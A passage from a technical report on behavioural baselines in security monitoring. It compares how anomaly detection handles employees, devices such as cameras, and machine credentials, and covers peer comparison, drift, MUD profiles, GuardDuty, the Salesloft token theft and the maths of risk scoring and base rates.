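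Long windows miss misuse that resembles an entity's older activity. Suppose the clerk moved from purchasing to accounts five months ago and still has her old permissions. If she opens the purchasing contracts today, no first-time signal appears, because she opened them within the past 180 days. The 10-day window can still show that the action is uncommon for her now.

Short windows miss slow theft. If a thief spreads the copying evenly over several weeks, then after the first week every day in a seven-day window includes copying, and no day looks like a burst. Short windows also raise false alarms about activity that recurs at intervals longer than the window. The seven days before a month end never include the previous month end, so the clerk's busiest day can look like a burst every month.

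Products combine long and short windows. The SRI system compared the last few hundred audit records with a profile of the previous few months, and Sentinel evaluates the same event against several windows. Somebody still has to decide which disagreements between the long and short windows deserve an alert.

### Peers and the whole organisation

Comparing an entity with its peers can expose misuse that began before the warm-up, which comparing it with its own history cannot. If one clerk has always read 150 files a day and the others read 50, the peer comparison shows the difference.

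Ghantasala and colleagues measure this difference for a count such as sign-ins or applications used:

z = (user's count − peers' median) / (1.4826 × peers' median distance from that median + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero when all peers have the same count. Medians are useful here because one very active colleague would distort a mean.

According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, Sentinel compares an action with the user's own history, with the user's peers and with everyone in the organisation. An analyst can combine these comparisons, for example by searching for failed sign-ins from a country that is new for the user and uncommon among the user's peers. If three salespeople have just flown to the same trade fair in Milan, the second condition may exclude their failed sign-ins from the results.

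The software first has to identify each user's peers. Sentinel ranks them by shared security groups, mailing lists and similar memberships, and stores the top 20. It gives small groups more weight using a formula called TF-IDF, which search engines use to give rare words more weight than common ones. In the standard form of the formula, a group's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the total number of people to the size of the group. In a company of 400, a mailing list of everyone would have a weight of zero, and an accounts group with eight members would have a weight of 3.9.

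Membership lists may not show who works together. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, used to detect insider threats at Google since 2018, that identifies many of a person's peers from records of collaboration. It counts shared meetings, with less weight for large ones, and code reviews, with more weight for frequent and recent ones. It also adds people who share a manager, a manager's manager or a cost centre. The system refreshes this information daily, so a person's peers change soon after she joins a new team.

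Facade describes a person mainly by their peers, and a document or table by the people who have opened it before. A neural network learns to place the two descriptions close together when they come from a real access. Google has few recorded attacks to learn from, so Facade creates artificial ones by pairing one person's access with another person's description, and the network learns to tell these from the real pairs.

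Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, ideal training ranks accesses by a ratio called lift:

lift = P(access | person's description) / P(access)

Suppose the table of suppliers' bank details accounts for 2 per cent of all accesses at the wholesaler, but 30 per cent of accesses by the clerk's peers. The lift is the peer share divided by the overall share, which is 15, so her access is unremarkable. If the share among warehouse staff is 0.1 per cent, the lift for one of them is 0.05. Dividing by the overall share means that access to a table is not suspicious just because the table is rarely used.

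Peer comparison also has limits. Facade leaves out the first access to any resource, because there is no earlier access to compare it with. It also leaves out resources that more than 2,000 people open in a day. Any comparison with peers makes the one person in a team with an unusual job look suspicious, and it misses bad habits that the whole team shares.

### An entity with no history

A clerk who started on Monday has no past to compare with, so every application she opens is new. This is the cold-start problem. Ghantasala and colleagues fill the gap with the baseline of her role and move gradually to her own:

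blended baseline = n/(n + κ) × her own + κ/(n + κ) × her role's

Here n is the number of events she has produced, and κ (kappa) sets how quickly the weight shifts from the department's average to her own. Suppose κ is 100, she averages 80 files a day and the department averages 50. After 25 events, her own average has a weight of one fifth, and the baseline is 56 files a day. After 300 events, the weight is three quarters, and the baseline is 72.5.

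Blending works for amounts but not for lists, because values such as countries can't be averaged. Ghantasala and colleagues switch off the signals for new values until an entity has a minimum history. This spares analysts many alerts about new employees, but it also means that a thief who takes over a new account won't trigger those signals for some time. Comparison with peers can cover part of that period. If nobody in the accounts department has ever connected from a particular country, a connection from there is odd even on a new clerk's first day.

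Facade largely avoids the problem for people because it keeps no personal history of each user's accesses. It needs only the new clerk's role and peers, and the company has her manager and cost centre on record before she opens a file.

### Warm-up and contaminated data

The length of the warm-up depends on what the baseline has to learn. Most of Canale's simulations last 36 hours and use the first 12 for warm-up, which is long enough to collect common pairs but does not cover a full day or a weekend. For a dataset covering 17 months of simulated office work, Canale used a 30-day warm-up. Microsoft's *Tutorial* tells customers to start looking for Sentinel's insights about a week after they switch on the behavioural analysis. A week of data is not enough to determine whether an action is the first in 180 days, unless the software can also read older logs. At the wholesaler, if the warm-up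 ended on the 25th, the clerk's first month-end work would set off alerts.

Most methods assume that nearly all the training data are harmless, although an attack during the warm-up becomes part of the baseline. Kantchelian and colleagues make this assumption when they train Facade on a year of Google's logs, although they can filter out known incidents. They report that small amounts of malicious activity in the training data did no serious damage. This result should not be extended to personal baselines, because Facade trains one model on the activity of more than 100,000 people, and one thief's share of that is tiny. In a personal baseline for a stolen account, the thief's activity may be half the data.

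Most systems keep learning after the warm-up because people change jobs and companies replace software. Canale's baselines do this, and the SRI system updated its profiles every night. As a result, a system can also learn the activity of a later attack as normal.

Ghantasala and colleagues propose a quarantine that keeps flagged events out of the baseline until an expert has reviewed them. Harmless events then enter the baseline, and malicious ones stay out permanently. If nobody does the review, the clerk's new laptop never becomes part of the baseline, and the software may keep raising signals about it. The quarantine also doesn't protect the baseline from malicious events that go unflagged.

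### Slow change

A baseline that keeps learning can absorb a harmful change if each step is small enough to pass for ordinary variation.

Suppose somebody uses the clerk's account to steal files, and raises the number it opens by 2 per cent each working day, starting from 50. After 60 working days the account opens 164 files a day. With exponential forgetting at α = 0.1 and the figures from the ten ordinary days, no day is more than 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, because the mean and the standard deviation rise along with the theft. This calculation leaves out month ends and normal daily variation. A threshold of three standard deviations would never flag a day, so a quarantine would remain empty.

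One defence is to keep a frozen copy of an earlier baseline and also compare new activity with that. Against the original mean of 50 and standard deviation of 2.6, the same theft passes three standard deviations on the eighth day. But if the clerk takes over a colleague's suppliers, her normal work will no longer match the copy, and somebody has to check the change and approve a new one. The frozen copy also includes any misuse already under way when the software made it.

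Delayed updates need less attention. The software leaves the most recent weeks out of the baseline, so it compares today's activity with an older period. With a delay of 20 working days, the account in the example would always open 49 per cent more files than it did at the end of that period. The delay also gives analysts time to discover an attack and remove it before it enters the baseline. But a legitimate change, such as a new job, can keep raising signals for at least as long as the delay.

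Comparison with peers works without any record of the past. The other clerks still open about 50 files a day, so the account stands out more each week. This defence fails if the whole department's work grows at the same time, and it cannot be used for the nightly backup service, which has no peers. A frozen copy is better for that service because an engineer can approve each planned change to its routine.

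## What is normal for people, devices and machine credentials

The clerk, her laptop and the backup service can all have the same kinds of baseline, but how useful each baseline is depends on how steady the entity's behaviour is and how often harmless events disrupt it. For example, a sign-in at an unusual hour is much stronger evidence of a problem for the backup service than for the clerk.

### People: hours, places, applications and role

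Sign-in records contain most of what distinguishes one employee's working pattern from another's. The framework that Ghantasala and colleagues specify collects the time, device, browser, application, authentication method, network address and outcome of each sign-in attempt. It calculates five figures for each user from the last 14 days: the numbers of applications, network addresses, devices and types of request, and the share of attempts that succeeded.

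It calculates the same figures for each role, each device and what the framework calls contexts, such as everyone who uses one service or signs in at a certain time of day. The role baseline shows that signing in to fifteen applications in a fortnight may be ordinary for an IT support engineer but strange for an accounts clerk. Only the device baseline shows that a warehouse computer that five people have used since Monday may be odd, even if each of them has behaved normally.

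Some attacks on accounts do not show up in any individual baseline. Somebody with a list of stolen passwords may try 300 accounts twice each, and two failed sign-ins are not unusual for one person. The framework therefore also groups attempts by source, in one-hour windows. It measures how many accounts each address has tried, the share of attempts that failed and the share of accounts for which the address is new. It also measures the spacing of the attempts, because very even spacing suggests a script.

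Individual and role baselines are necessary because some people are much more active than others. Canale measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody is equally active and close to 1 when one person accounts for nearly all the activity. The simulated staff scored 0.05 with default settings. Real sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory scored 0.70, although some of those accounts belonged to automated programs. A single company-wide threshold would be too low for the busiest people and too high for most others.

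### Leave, new jobs and rare visits

When a clerk returns from a two-week holiday, the framework has no events for her in its 14-day window, so it treats her account like a new employee's. A thief who used her account on her first morning back would not set off the signals for new devices and places.

When people change roles, they start using new applications and records and working with new colleagues within a few days. Individually, these changes resemble the activity of an intruder exploring the network. The analytics software can recognise the change of role if it is connected to the personnel system. Ghantasala and colleagues call such information organisational context and use it to filter out expected activity, such as a planned migration or the finance team's work at the end of a quarter. The filter needs narrow limits, because exempting everything the finance team does in the last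 week of March would also exempt anything an intruder does with a stolen finance account that week.

Rare but legitimate access is harder to recognise as normal. Suppose a specialist covers one clinic at a hospital and signs in to its patient records only every six months, or returns after a year away. Even a long look-back window may no longer contain the last visit, so the device, the network and the records all look new, as they would if someone had stolen a dormant account. The hospital's rota would help by showing whether a visit was due, since there is no more sign-in data to consult. Disabling the account between visits would also help, because somebody would then have to approve re-enabling it.

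### What a stolen account looks like

In one of Canale's simulated thefts, an account is active in Zurich and, 40 minutes later, in São Paulo. A list of known places would flag São Paulo as new, but it would also flag a business trip there. Dividing distance by time distinguishes the theft from the trip. The cities are about 9,600 km apart, so the owner would have had to travel at more than 14,000 km/h. Harmless activity can also trigger this check, because a virtual private network can make somebody in Zurich appear to be in Brazil.

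A thief with a working password can avoid such conspicuous behaviour. Ghantasala and colleagues inserted five kinds of artificial activity into real sign-in records from Los Alamos and measured how well their anomaly score separated each kind from ordinary days. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a day with the inserted activity scores higher than a day without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

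| Inserted activity | What it consisted of | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | 50 to 150 evenly spaced failures by a service, with a new authentication type | 0.99 |
| Brute force | 40 to 150 sign-ins to one familiar computer within an hour, nearly all failing | 0.97 |
| Reconnaissance | 15 to 40 sign-ins to new computers within two hours | 0.97 |
| Use of a stolen credential | a few successful sign-ins from one or two new computers | 0.70 |
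| Slow, quiet access | sign-ins to two or three new computers at night | 0.64 |

The easiest to detect was a fault, and the hardest were the two that most resemble an intruder who already has the password.

The framework also did poorly against real intrusions in the same records, carried out by a red team (testers who act as attackers). Of 13,102 user-days (one user's activity on one day), 60 involved the red team. The framework's AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.76 for both an isolation forest that used only simple counts and a rule that ranked user-days by the number of new computers. The ten highest-scoring user-days each day included seven of the 60 for the framework, eleven for the forest and three for the rule. With so few attacks, these differences are uncertain. The laboratory's data also contain no job roles, so the test used clusters of users who behaved alike instead. Still, the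 result gives a buyer no reason to assume that more features make a better baseline.

The later stages of the framework are meant to categorise the events flagged by the anomaly score. Experts review these events and write rules that assign them to categories such as those in the table. The labelled events then train a classifier, which can leave an event unlabelled if it resembles none of the categories. When the researchers withheld one category from training, the classifier left 93 per cent of the reconnaissance unlabelled, but it labelled 83 per cent of the slow, quiet access as expected activity. A team that relied on it would have dismissed most of those intrusions.

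### Devices: a laptop and a camera

For a device, the useful features are the machines it contacts, the ports it uses (numbered channels that usually indicate the type of service), the amount of data it sends and receives, and the timing of that traffic. How useful they are depends on how many jobs the device does.

The clerk's laptop contacts new websites every day, and its software changes whenever she or the IT department installs something. Canale tested how such changes affect one common signal, a program that no computer in the company has run before. When there were few harmless installations, a system that combined signals found 70 per cent of the attacks that used new malicious programs. With 300 harmless new programs a day, the system found 5 per cent, because it gives less weight to signals that fire often.

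The wholesaler also has a camera over its loading bay. It sends video to a recorder in the building, gets the time from one server and occasionally checks the maker's website for updates. A connection to any other destination is worth checking. If the camera tries to connect to the finance database, an analyst can see the problem without using statistics.

Timing can expose a compromised laptop that sends very little data. In one of Canale's simulated attacks, a laptop contacts an outside machine about every 80 seconds, much more evenly than a person browses. The spacing of events is worth measuring, but none of Canale's detectors did so, so there is no measured result for it. A detector that used spacing would need exceptions for mail programs and update checkers, which also make contact at regular intervals. Spacing is less useful for the camera, because nearly everything the camera does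 is regular.

Faults change the same features. If the recorder fails, the camera may try to reach it hundreds of times an hour. If the camera's network connection fails, its traffic stops, and the software will detect this only if it also checks whether expected activity is missing.

### Traffic the maker declares

The maker of a single-purpose device can write down its normal traffic in advance. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) sets out a standard for this, known as MUD. When the device joins a network, it sends out a web address. A program on the network, the MUD manager, downloads the maker's file from that address and turns it into access rules for the router or switch. The maker signs the file so the manager can check that nobody has altered it.

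In one of the specification's examples, a printer's file lets anyone use the two ports for print jobs, lets only local machines open the management page, and denies everything else. Because the maker cannot know how a customer's network is laid out, files can also refer to classes, such as "devices from the same manufacturer", which the local network replaces with actual addresses.

Lear and colleagues exclude laptops, phones and other general-purpose computers, because no manufacturer can foresee what their owners will do with them. They also exclude devices with few uses but very broad communication patterns. Even for a printer, the manufacturer's file is a suggestion that the network's administrator may change or ignore.

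A declared profile has several advantages over a learned one: it needs no warm-up, it cannot learn an attack already under way as normal behaviour, and it can list a connection that the device makes once a year. *From Source Code to Network Profile* (Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues, 2026) reviews the alternative of generating the profile from observed traffic. MudGee, one tool that does this, needs four to six months of traffic for a representative sample. It can still miss connections that occur only during an update or after a failure, and enforcing the resulting profile would then block them.

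Few makers have adopted MUD, however. Lotto and colleagues attribute this largely to the work of writing and maintaining accurate profiles, since knowledge of a device's traffic may be spread across several teams. Their tool, AutoMUD, reads the device's source code, uses a language model to interpret the networking parts, and links each rule to the code that justifies it. It recovered the expected profile in a test on Linux code that included two download programs and a remote-login program, but such code differs greatly from the firmware of a commercial camera. Source code also shows everything a device can do, including functions a particular customer has switched off.

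The rules in a declared profile cover destinations, ports, protocols and directions, but not how much a device usually sends or when. If an intruder makes the loading-bay camera send fifty times its normal volume to the maker's own cloud service, the profile still permits every connection, but a learned baseline of volume would show the change. A declared profile therefore works well alongside a baseline that tracks how much the device sends and when.

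Older devices may not announce a web address, so the network must work out which profile applies to them. *Semantic Matching of Behavioral Primitives for MUD-Based IoT Device Identification* (Witt and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) compared real traffic with 28 public profiles containing 1,023 rules, or about 37 per device. Matching rules by similarity of meaning worked better early on, when the observed traffic overlapped only slightly with a profile and exact matches provided little evidence. Exact matching became more effective once enough overlap had accumulated.

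### How device traffic changes over two years

Even a device with one job changes its behaviour over time. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, recorded 21 types of household and office device in a laboratory for more than two years. Using data from the last three months of 2021, they trained a model to recognise each type from 22 features of its encrypted web traffic, such as packet counts, sizes and timing. They then left the model unchanged through 2022 and 2023.

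The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1, started at 0.974. It began to fall around the middle of 2022 and partly recovered in the second half of 2023. These scores are averages, and results varied widely between devices. Six device types, including a Philips lighting hub, stayed recognisable throughout. Eleven, including a Google smart speaker, became harder to recognise over time. Others, such as a JVCKENWOOD home hub, became harder to recognise and then easier again.

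The study measured whether a model could tell device types apart, which only indirectly indicates how many false alarms a baseline would raise. It does show that three months of clean data can go out of date within a year even without an attack, probably because of firmware updates and other software changes. *Unsupervised Baseline Clustering and Incremental Adaptation for IoT Device Traffic Profiling* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that were not updated lost up to 40 per cent of their performance on traffic from outside their training period.

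Azizi and colleagues also found that retraining the model only on traffic that a drift detector had picked out worked less well than using a random sample, because the detector kept selecting the same part of the new behaviour. An analyst who reviews only a device's alerts when correcting its baseline could likewise miss part of its new behaviour.

### Service accounts and API keys

The backup service makes the same few calls from one server with one client program, at the same hour and in about the same volume. A thief who copies its key can imitate some of this, such as the client program's label, but usually wants different data and connects from a different address.

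Nearly all the harmless changes come from the people who maintain the service. They move it to another server, update a software library in a way that changes the client's label, or rerun a failed job. They also sometimes replace keys, and the new key starts with no history if the software attached the baseline to the old key instead of to the service. Faults tend to be repetitive. A service with an expired password keeps failing at regular intervals until somebody fixes it, which is why misconfiguration was so easy to detect in the Los Alamos test.

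Amazon GuardDuty applies baselines to API calls in customers' accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS's *Finding details* lists what GuardDuty profiles for each identity, including the organisation that owns the caller's network, the client software and the storage bucket (a named container for files). GuardDuty keeps similar profiles for the whole account and for each bucket, so it can distinguish a network that is new for one key from one that is new for the entire company. It labels past behaviour as frequent if it occurred daily or weekly, infrequent if a few times a month, and rare if less than once a month.

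According to AWS's *How you can use Amazon GuardDuty to detect suspicious activity* (2021), GuardDuty's underlying model is based on a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns which combinations of features are probable by learning to compress and reconstruct examples. Unlike a list of past calls, the model can rate a call as probable even if it is new for the user. For example, if an engineer who manages databases lists the backups of another database, the model may treat the call as part of her normal work.

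An unusual call leads to an alert only if it is also of a kind that attackers use. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* sorts these alerts, whose names end in "AnomalousBehavior", by the stage of an attack:

| Stage of the attack | Example of an unusual call | Default severity |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | list the access keys | low |
| Initial access | start a session | medium |
| Credential access | read a stored secret | medium |
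| Persistence | create a new access key | medium |
| Privilege escalation | add a user to a group | medium |
| Defence evasion | stop the logging | medium |
| Exfiltration | make a snapshot of stored data | high |
| Impact | delete a group of firewall rules | high |

The alert also lists other unusual calls that the same identity made at about the same time, and whether each succeeded. A run of refused calls suggests that someone is testing what a stolen key can do. The exfiltration alert in the table covers only management operations, such as making a snapshot or setting up replication, so catching a thief who reads individual records requires a different detector.

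When AWS introduced this model, it reported that alerts about unusual account activity had fallen by more than half on average, while coverage had grown by more than 300 per cent. AWS was comparing the model with its own previous product, and it did not publish recall or precision.

GuardDuty also has a check that resembles a declared profile. AWS can issue temporary credentials for one virtual server only. If requests using those credentials come from a different AWS account's network, GuardDuty raises an alert, normally of high severity. This check needs no history of the server's behaviour because the credentials' purpose defines where they should be used.

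### Two detectors on the same cloud logs

*Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple detector with a complex one on AWS logs from five organisations. The researchers, who all work at the security company CrowdStrike, trained both detectors on about 57 days of logs and tested them on the next three days.

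The simple detector counts how often each account has used each resource, service, type of call and kind of client software, then adds up penalties for each new event. With the example weights, a service the account rarely uses adds 0.2, a rarely used resource 0.15, a rare type of call 0.1 and rare client software 0.05. A refused request adds 0.2, as does a burst of more than 50 events in five minutes. The detector raises an alert at 0.5. A thief who used a stolen key on an unfamiliar service and resource, with an unfamiliar type of call and client, would score exactly 0.5 even if no request was refused.

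The complex detector treats the logs as a graph in which each event is a line between an account and a resource. A neural network keeps a memory for every account and resource and updates it with each event. In training, it learns to give high scores to real lines and low scores to invented ones, such as a line between an account and a resource that the account has never used. After training, a low score marks an unlikely event. A second network uses the account and the type of call but not the resource, because organisations create new resources all the time and each would otherwise set off alerts.

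To protect the model from bad training data, the researchers also give refused requests and unlikely client software a lower target score in training, however common they are. Otherwise, if an account were under attack during the training period, the model could learn that a string of refusals is routine.

A cloud-security expert reviewed every alert from both detectors and judged whether it might be a security risk:

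| Organisation | Graph model: alerts | Graph model: possible risks | Counting: alerts | Counting: possible risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 9 | 149 | 6 |
| 2 | 79 | 3 | 127 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 807 | 93 | 2,578 | 61 |
| 5 | 62 | 6 | 500 | 9 |
| Total | 1,066 | 124 | 3,358 | 76 |

About 12 per cent of the graph model's alerts concerned a possible risk, compared with 2 per cent of the counting method's. Most of these possible risks were of the lowest grade, but the graph model found ten events of at least medium risk and the counting method found one. Only one expert reviewed the alerts. The expert did not review events that neither method had flagged, so the number of attacks both missed is unknown.

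Counting found one medium-risk event that the graph model missed. Somebody manually deleted a storage bucket from a browser. The same account had used that bucket several times, so the graph model treated the deletion as normal activity. A memory that adapts quickly reduces false alarms, but it can also make a destructive act look like a continuation of harmless ones.

The most serious findings came from accounts that seemed to belong to people. These users connected cloud storage to their computers as if it were a local disk, using outside tools, and then made destructive calls. Nandan and colleagues observed fewer severe alerts in organisations that automate their cloud administration and restrict what people can do by hand. Normal behaviour is easier to define for a key that only a program uses than for one that engineers also use for one-off tasks.

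### Volume by the hour

A service that runs on a fixed schedule needs a baseline that accounts for the time. Canale's experiment on bulk data theft included a test of a baseline that ignored the hour. In the same experiment, new volume baselines caught 29 of 39 cases that had previously been missed.

The main version counts the rows each account reads from each table in each clock hour, and compares the count with the same hour on other days. For copying between sites, it compares the bytes sent in each ten-minute period. It uses logarithms, so a tenfold increase counts equally whether the usual amount is large or small. If an account has fewer than five earlier counts for that hour, it compares the new count with the account's other hours, then with its other tables, and finally with other accounts that read the same table. The second version is the same but pools all hours.

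Comparing traffic with the same time of day, rather than with all hours, matters because of backups. Between 01:00 and 04:30, backup traffic in the simulation is about 30 times its daytime level. Suppose a link carries 1 GB every ten minutes by day and 30 GB every ten minutes during those hours, and a thief sends 10 GB in ten minutes at three in the afternoon. That is ten times the usual afternoon level, but on a logarithmic scale it is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for all hours. The harmless backup is 2.4 above, so a threshold low enough to catch the thief would also raise an alert every night.

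Canale's results follow this pattern:

| Simulated theft | Cases | Found with hourly baselines | Found with pooled hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 39 | 29 | 24 |
| Copying between sites | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Reading or scanning whole tables | 25 | 22 | 22 |

The hourly baselines raised no false alarms of their own, while the pooled baselines raised ten, all on backup traffic during the backup window. The choice of baseline did not change the total for table reads, so using hourly baselines mattered mainly where the theft used the same channel as the backups.

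Canale wrote these baselines after seeing which thefts had escaped, so the experiment measures how well they fix a known gap and does not predict how well they would catch new attacks. In a harder simulation with delayed logs, staff changes and subtler attacks, the hourly version found 17 of 27 cases and the pooled version 14. An hourly baseline also misses a thief who copies roughly as much data at 01:30 as the backup does.

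### The stolen Salesloft tokens

Salesloft's Drift tokens, stolen in August 2025, were credentials of this kind. Each token let the Drift chatbot use one customer's Salesforce account, so normal calls made with it would have come from Drift's servers and supported the chatbot's work.

By contrast, Google's investigators described thieves who counted the records in several of the main tables, exported large volumes of them, and then searched the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys. The thieves deleted their query jobs afterwards, but the logs of the queries survived. The investigators also published the network addresses and client-software labels that the thieves had used. Some of the addresses were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and some of the labels belonged to general-purpose scripting tools.

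The caller's address, software, query type and data volume were therefore all available as signals, and a customer could have compared them with the history of its own token. Salesforce could see more, since the same unfamiliar addresses were using many customers' tokens within a few days. Grouping events by source, as Ghantasala and colleagues do for sign-ins, is meant to reveal this pattern.

The theft nevertheless continued for at least ten days, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google does not explain in its account how the theft was first detected. The case is good evidence that valid machine credentials can behave abnormally in several ways at once, but it is not evidence that behavioural baselines detected the theft.

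### The three kinds compared

| | People | Devices | Service accounts and API keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most useful features | hours, places, devices, applications, role | destinations, ports, volume, timing | calls, caller's address, client software, volume, schedule |
| Regularity | low, and very different from person to person | high for a camera, low for a laptop | high if only one program uses the credential |
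| Harmless changes | leave, a new job, travel, rare visits | firmware updates, new software | server moves, new keys, library updates, reruns |
| Signs of theft or compromise | impossible travel, new computers, exploration | new destinations, evenly spaced contact with an outside machine | new address or client, unfamiliar calls, bulk reads at the wrong hour |
| Signs of a fault | repeated failed sign-ins after a password change | constant retries, or silence | evenly spaced failures |
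| Hardest misuse to see | a few quiet sign-ins with the right password | excess data sent to a permitted destination | theft that matches the job's usual hour and volume |
| Source of expected behaviour other than history | personnel records, rotas | the maker's MUD file | the credential's stated purpose, the job schedule |

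## Scoring deviations and combining them into risk

A baseline alone doesn't show an analyst which deviations to investigate first. On one morning, the clerk might open 58 supplier files instead of the usual 50, the loading-bay camera might contact a new server, and the backup service might finish twenty minutes late. To rank these deviations, the software has to turn each one into a number, put the numbers on a common scale and combine the evidence about each entity.

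### Three measures of a single deviation

The z-score measures how far a value is from the mean, in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The clerk opens an average of 50 files on ordinary days, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so a day with 58 files has a z-score of 3.1. If her counts follow a bell curve, she would reach that level on about one day in 1,000. Canale's volume baselines raise a signal at a z-score of 4, which observations that follow a bell curve exceed about once in 30,000.

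Many counts in security logs don't follow a bell curve, because most are small and a few are very large. Suppose the number of records an IT engineer opens each day follows an exponential distribution, a skewed curve whose mean and standard deviation are equal, with a mean of 40. A z-score of 4 then means 200 records. The engineer reaches that on about one day in 150, roughly 200 times as often as would happen under a bell curve. A day with no records has a z-score of only −1, so the software would never flag the engineer's account for going inactive. Taking logarithms of the counts first, as Canale's hourly baselines do, reduces the skew.

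A percentile needs no assumption about the curve's shape. The software counts how many past values were at least as large as the new one:

tail share = (past values at least as large + 1) / (past values + 1)

If the clerk has 250 days of history and has never opened more than 160 files, a day with 200 files has a tail share of 1/251, or 0.4 per cent. A day with 20,000 files gets the same score, because the measure does not reflect how far a value exceeds the previous maximum. A percentile threshold also flags a fixed share of observations. Canale's Isolation Forest flags hours above the 99.5th percentile for their type. With 343 devices active around the clock, it would flag about 41 device-hours on a day when nothing had happened.

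Surprisal starts from the probability of the event:

surprisal = −log₂ P(event)

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each additional bit halves the probability. After the clerk opens an invoice and a supplier record, she approves the payment 75 per cent of the time, which gives approval a surprisal of 0.4 bits. She searches old correspondence 20 per cent of the time, which gives a surprisal of 2.3 bits. In 120 cases, she has never changed the bank details at that point. Adding one to the count of each of the four possible actions keeps the surprisal finite and gives a change a probability of 1 in 124, or 7.0 bits. Ghantasala and colleagues measure the rarity of sign-ins in the same way, but with natural logarithms.

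Surprisals are convenient because they add up when events are independent. Suppose the backup service uses a new address on one night in 128 and starts at an odd hour on one night in 128. Each event has a surprisal of 7 bits. If the two are independent, their combined surprisal is 14 bits, or one night in 16,384. But a server move can cause both at once. If they always occur together, the pair is no rarer than either one, and the sum greatly overstates how unusual the night was.

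Surprisal also misleads when an attribute has many possible values. If the clerk is equally likely to open any of 4,000 supplier records, every routine lookup scores 12 bits, higher than the change of bank details. Subtracting the attribute's average surprisal corrects this by reducing the score of each routine lookup to zero.

### Putting different entities on one scale

Suppose the engineer's record count has a z-score of 5 today and the camera's traffic has a z-score of 4. The camera deserves attention first because its deviation is rarer, although a ranking by z-score would put the engineer first. With the skewed curve above, the engineer has such a day about once in 400, while the camera, if its traffic follows a bell curve, has one about once in 30,000.

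Calibration converts raw scores so that the same number means the same thing for every entity. One method replaces each raw score with the share of past scores for that entity type that were at least as high. This method needs a lot of history. For example, ninety days of one camera's traffic is too little to show which scores occur only once in 30,000 days. Pooling data from all the cameras helps if they behave alike.

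Rescaling is a weaker remedy. According to Google Cloud's *Risk Analytics overview*, its product normalises entity risk scores by the min-max method, which subtracts the lowest score from each score and divides by the range. For example, scores of 10, 20 and 40 become 0, 0.33 and 1. If a fourth entity then scores 400, the one with 40 drops from 1 to 0.08, although nothing about it has changed. The method also gives the highest-scoring entity a 1 on a quiet day, when even that entity's original score is low.

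In a second, stricter sense, calibration means that 80 per cent of alerts scored 0.8 should turn out to be real attacks. The Brier score tests this by averaging the squared difference between each alert's score and its outcome, counted as 1 for a real attack and 0 for a false alarm, so lower is better. For an alert scored 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the attack is real and 0.81 if it is a false alarm. Canale reports a Brier score of 0.24 for the basic version of the combination rule described below, and 0.10 for a tuned version that also spreads risk between entities. Scoring every alert 0.5 would give 0.25. The basic version's scores are useful for sorting alerts, but an analyst therefore shouldn't read a risk of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance of an attack.

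Calibration can also fail while the ranking stays good. Canale trained a classifier of malicious files on three months of data, with a threshold meant to flag 0.1 per cent of harmless files. Over the next eleven months, the classifier still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly. But in two of those months it flagged 0.35 and 0.62 per cent of harmless files, so a team monitoring only the ranking would have missed a sixfold rise in false alarms.

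### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

Even a well-calibrated score runs into a problem of numbers if every unusual event raises an alarm. Precision follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / [P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) + P(harmless) × P(alarm | harmless)]

If 35 of the 415,000 daily events on Canale's simulated network are attacks, a detector that flags all 35 along with 0.1 per cent of the harmless events raises 415 false alarms. Its precision is 35 / (35 + 415), or 7.8 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for lower error rates and for a day with a single attack event.

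| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Precision with 35 attack events | Precision with one attack event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 415 | 7.8% | 0.24% |
| 0.01% | 41.5 | 46% | 2.4% |
| 0.001% | 4.15 | 89% | 19% |

The last column is closer to real life. The simulation contains about 35 separate attacks a day, each with one or more events, and Canale acknowledges that a real organisation would face far fewer.

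*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to a small Unix site with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of the site's alarms would be real. Reducing detection to 70 per cent lowers that share only to 58 per cent. Raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 lowers the share to about 2 per cent, even with perfect detection. Improving recall therefore does little for precision until the false-alarm rate is extremely low.

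Axelsson expected staff to stop believing the alarms well before that point. Studies in power stations and paper mills suggested that operators would stop trusting a device that was wrong half the time, though nobody had yet run such experiments with security staff.

The calculation assumes that each attack gets one chance to set off an alarm. Axelsson acknowledged that this assumption fits anomaly detection less well, because somebody using a stolen identity may leave many unusual events. Scoring entities takes advantage of this, but the software has to weigh the evidence and require more than a single flagged event. The simulated network logs about 2,000 events a day per person. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them independently, 86 per cent of the staff will have at least one flagged event each day.

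### Canale's combination rule

Canale's rule first gives each signal a weight:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here s is the signal's own score, from 0 to 1, and f is how many times a day its rule or baseline fires across the network. Under this method, called rarity weighting, a rule that fires ten times a day loses half its weight.

Each new signal then raises the entity's risk r:

r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

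This formula is known as a noisy-OR. If each weight were the probability that its signal reflected a real problem, and the signals were independent, r would be the probability that at least one of them did. r can approach 1 but never exceed it. The risk halves every six hours between signals.

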